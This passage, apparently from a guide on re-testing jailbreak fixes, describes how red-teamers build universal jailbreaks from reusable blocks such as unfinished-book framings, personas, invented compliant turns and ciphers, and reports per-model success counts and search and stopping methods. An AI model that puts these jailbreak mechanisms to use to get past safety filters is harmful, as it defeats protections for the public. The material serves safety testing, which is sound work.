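These models are small and from one family, and leading models are vastly larger. The gap in agreement between models that share a run and models that share only the data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, so it may be smaller in large models. The main judge also missed many refusals, which gave an average success rate of 53%, whereas the researchers' own labels suggest about 28%. However, their labels for a sample of responses from four models confirmed that models from the same run agree more.

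### Building new attacks from known parts

Because individual prompts stop working so easily, a re-test also needs attacks that the developer has never received. The AI Security Leaderboard provides a way to produce them in bulk. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks:

- 23 carry the request, for example as the missing chapter of an unfinished book.
- 21 add something around it, such as a persona or invented earlier turns in which the model complied.
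- 17 transform the content, for example into a cipher or an image.
- 6 are fixed follow-up messages, such as a request for more detail.

There are more than 100 million valid combinations. Most of the blocks come from published papers, code repositories and online forums, but the team usually rewrote them because it expected providers to have patched exact copies.

To reduce the amount of testing, the team tested its 1,000 random combinations, and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer, in three stages. In each domain of harm, an attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both stages then had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain, the threshold for a universal jailbreak. An attack that truly works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, while one that works 25% of the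 time has about an 11% chance, so this stage removes most weak attacks after only eight requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost per jailbreak is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so it depends on how the team counts them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives this cost as $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity. Timm and colleagues also estimated that an attacker would spend $206 to find and confirm a single jailbreak in the same domain, after correcting for near-duplicates.

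The expert's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones, but both worked best in much the same domains. Across the two vulnerable models and five domains, the rank correlation between the expert and random success rates was 0.93. A low-effort random search can therefore find a model's weak domains, but it greatly understates how often a skilled attacker could succeed in them.

The zeros have different causes. With no jailbreak applied, the interface for Fable 5 rejected every harmful request before the model wrote anything. The interface for GPT-5.6 Sol let through most requests about chemistry, explosives and radiological or nuclear weapons, so the model or a later filter must have stopped those.

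The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The team left out dynamic attacks because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Such attacks can still work on strong models when static ones have stopped improving.

### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, but the other four domains showed no such improvement. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks on the newer model overall.

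A filter may explain the result for biology. Grok 4.5's interface rejected more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model answered, compared with about 39% in chemistry and at most 8% in the other three domains. If so, the model may be as likely to help with biology as before, and requests in a format the filter can't read could succeed again.

Since counts of jailbreaks can't show whether a weakness moved, a more useful measure is the lift of each building block b, which Timm and colleagues calculated for individual models:

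lift(b) = ASR(attacks that include b) − ASR(attacks that don't)

In the random pool, the blocks vary independently, so a consistent difference probably comes from the block itself. If the lift of fake forms falls from 5 points to 0 between two versions while the lift of personas rises from 0 to 5, the developer has closed one route and opened another, even though the total number of jailbreaks might stay the same. Comparing lifts for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 would show whether this happened between those versions.

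### A re-test in three steps

A tester can combine these methods with the records from the first round:

1. Replay the stored attacks unchanged, including those that failed the first time.
2. Run unseen variants of the same mechanism, which the tester withheld from the developer.
3. Run a fresh search with a fixed budget, on the old version as well as the new one.

Running the tests in this order saves effort. If the replay still works, the vulnerability is still open and the tester can report it at once, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the replay fails but the variants work, the fix was too narrow and the vulnerability is still open. The search is worth the effort mainly when the replay and the variants both fail, because it can find routes that nobody thought to store.

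All three steps should include harmless requests in the same format, such as one for a salad recipe on the card that once produced pancake recipes. If the new version refuses those too, the developer has blocked the format itself. That may be acceptable for a format hardly anyone uses, but blocking ordinary forms or fiction would mean refusing many legitimate requests.

The tester needs the old version for the search because a newly found attack might have worked on it too. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the tester has to rely on the first round's records, which cover only the attacks someone tried. The tester should also use the same budget for both versions, in attempts as well as money, because prices and answer lengths change.

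### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained a hosted model to refuse pancake recipes (all the numbers are invented). In the first round, a tester finds that a recipe card with blank fields gets a recipe on 82 of 100 requests. The tester writes 60 variants of the card, sends a random 30 to the developer and keeps the other 30. Six months later, the developer releases version 2 and announces a fix. Version 1 is still available, so the tester runs all the prompts on both versions.

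| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Stored recipe card | 82 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 30 withheld cards, 10 requests each | 231 of 300 | 6 of 300 |
| Salad recipes on the same cards | 96 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 400 random combinations | 11 | 9 |
| Best new attack, on 100 fresh requests | 6 of 100 | 71 of 100 |

The first four rows look like a success for the developer. Both the stored card and the cards the developer never received have almost stopped working, so the model hasn't just memorised one text. It also still fills in cards for salads, so it hasn't learned to refuse all cards.

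The search changes the conclusion. All 11 jailbreaks that it finds on version 1 use a card. The nine that it finds on version 2 don't use a card, and they all ask the model to play a ship's cook. The tester runs the best of these nine on 100 requests that the search did not use. It works on 71 of them on version 2 but on only 6 on version 1. The 95% intervals are about 62% to 79% and 3% to 12%, so chance can't explain the difference.

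The vulnerability has moved. Recipe cards no longer work, but the same recipes now get through by a route that version 1 blocked. The developer may have caused this by training version 2 to stay in character more consistently. A tester who reported only the totals, 11 and 9, would have concluded that little had changed, and one who stopped after testing the withheld cards would have reported a complete fix.

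If the ship's cook jailbreak had also worked on about 70 of 100 requests on version 1, the vulnerability would not have moved. The first search would have missed an existing weakness, which the tester should report as a separate vulnerability that is still open.

### What would justify "closed"

In the example, the tester could report "closed" if the first four rows stayed the same and the search found no route that was more open on version 2 than on version 1. The stored card and its unseen variants would then succeed about as rarely as direct requests, and the harmless cards would still work. The results should also hold at every reasoning setting and interface an attacker could use.

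The number of different variants matters more here than the number of attempts. Three hundred failures of a single card would show that it no longer works but reveal little about other cards. Cards that differ only in their field names barely count as different variants. The earlier formula for zero successes also applies when counting variants instead of attempts. If 30 randomly chosen variants all fail, up to about 9.5% of such variants could still work, and a tester needs 59 failed variants to bring that limit below 5%. This calculation assumes that the tester's variants resemble those an attacker would write.

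A verdict should also state its scope, such as "closed for recipe cards in the user's message, on the developer's own service, as of the test date".

A claim that a vulnerability is closed can determine whether people can use a model. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the jailbreak had been addressed. Timm and colleagues tested the model about two weeks later and found no universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. This is consistent with the claimed fix, but they only counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of cyber requests, so an attack that worked on half of them would not have qualified.

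### When to stop searching

The tester has to set the search budget in advance, because a search can always continue. Someone who keeps searching until an attack works will eventually report almost every model as vulnerable, and someone who stops when the results look good will report vulnerable models as secure. Searching past the budget can still be useful, but the tester should report those results separately because the first round had no equivalent search.

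If none of N random combinations works, the same formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/N on the share of all such combinations that work. An attacker who picks at random would then need at least N/3 tries on average, or about 333 for the leaderboard's 1,000 random combinations. Timm and colleagues multiply a minimum number of tries of this kind by the cost of testing each combination to get their minimum of about $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

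The limit applies only to random picks from the same building blocks. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. A random search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence about what an expert would find, and a tester who wants to support a "closed" verdict should also test some combinations chosen by an expert.

Attackers also don't test every candidate in full. Timm and colleagues estimate that trying each attack on eight requests first, and confirming only the promising attacks, reduces the effort of finding a universal jailbreak on the two vulnerable models by a factor of roughly 5 to 11. A tester should plan for an attacker who screens candidates this way.

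When a search does find something, the tester needs enough requests to confirm it. Timm and colleagues use a standard formula for the number:

n = [(z₁ · √(τ(1 − τ)) + z₂ · √((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))) / δ]²

Here τ is the threshold and δ is the margin above it that the test should detect. With z₁ = 1.645, an attack exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing, and with z₂ = 0.84, an attack that exceeds it by the margin has an 80% chance. For a threshold of 75% and a margin of 10 points, n is 103. Halving the margin to 5 points raises n to 441. The leaderboard's final stage used 72 requests per domain, so attacks close to 75% could have fallen on either side of the threshold by chance. Small changes in the number of universal jailbreaks between two versions are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

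Near-duplicates also complicate the count, because ten jailbreaks that share most of their building blocks may amount to one weakness that a developer can fix at once, rather than ten that need separate fixes. Timm and colleagues correct for this by measuring the overlap between each pair of attacks as the number of blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding blocks common to every attack. A tester can use the same measure to decide when a search has stopped finding anything new. If the last hundred combinations produced only jailbreaks similar to known ones, trying more combinations of the same blocks is unlikely to help, and the remaining budget should go to different blocks.

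When a model writes the attacks, the test result also depends on how capable that model is. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran four automated attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse, so that an attacker's refusal would not make a target look safe. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

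A tester who uses the same attacker model in every round will probably find fewer jailbreaks on a more capable successor, even if the developer hasn't improved its safeguards. Switching to a stronger attacker makes the new result hard to compare with the old one. The tester can avoid both problems by running the new attacker on both versions, and the old attacker too if the budget allows. Capability doesn't fully determine how well a model resists attacks. Four early Llama models resisted them much better than their capability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a sign that heavy safety training can keep a model secure for longer.

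### Benchmarks that renew their prompts

After a few rounds, the developer may have received or trained on most of a tester's stored attacks. Writing replacements by hand is slow, so *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates it with a method called JBDistill. Existing attack methods turn each of 200 harmful requests into many candidate prompts. JBDistill tries these on four small open-weight models and keeps the 500 that jailbreak the most models.

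Much of the benefit comes from the selection step. On ten models not used to build the set, the selected single-message prompts worked 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random 500 from the same candidates and 27.4% for old DAN prompts. Prompts that work on several practice models are less likely to depend on the quirks of one training run, the problem seen in the study of identically trained models.

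Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without any of its original prompts and ranked the ten models again. Of the 45 pairs of models, 41 stayed in the same order. A tester can therefore replace every prompt between rounds and still get a similar ranking.

A similar ranking doesn't mean equal success rates. If last year's prompts succeed 60% of the time against version 1 and this year's succeed 45% of the time against version 2, the new set may be weaker. To compare the versions, the tester has to run both on the new set, as with the fresh search. This is a good reason to save the weights of open models and to re-test hosted ones before the provider retires the old version.

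Choosing only the strongest prompts can also hide an improvement. Most of those prompts worked on most models, so the benchmark could clearly distinguish only 71.1% of model pairs. When the program instead chose the best prompts for each request in turn, average success fell to 73.3%, but the benchmark distinguished 84.4% of pairs. The second rule suits a re-test better because the tester mainly needs to detect a change.

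JBDistill could supply new prompts for the second and third steps of a re-test if the tester records which mechanism each prompt uses. Zhang and colleagues stress that it does not replace red-teaming. It also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, so the tester still needs the look-alikes. Each new set changes the wording of the attacks but keeps the same 200 underlying requests. A model that had learned to refuse those requests would seem resistant to every new set, so the tester should also replace some of the requests and run the new ones on both versions of the model.
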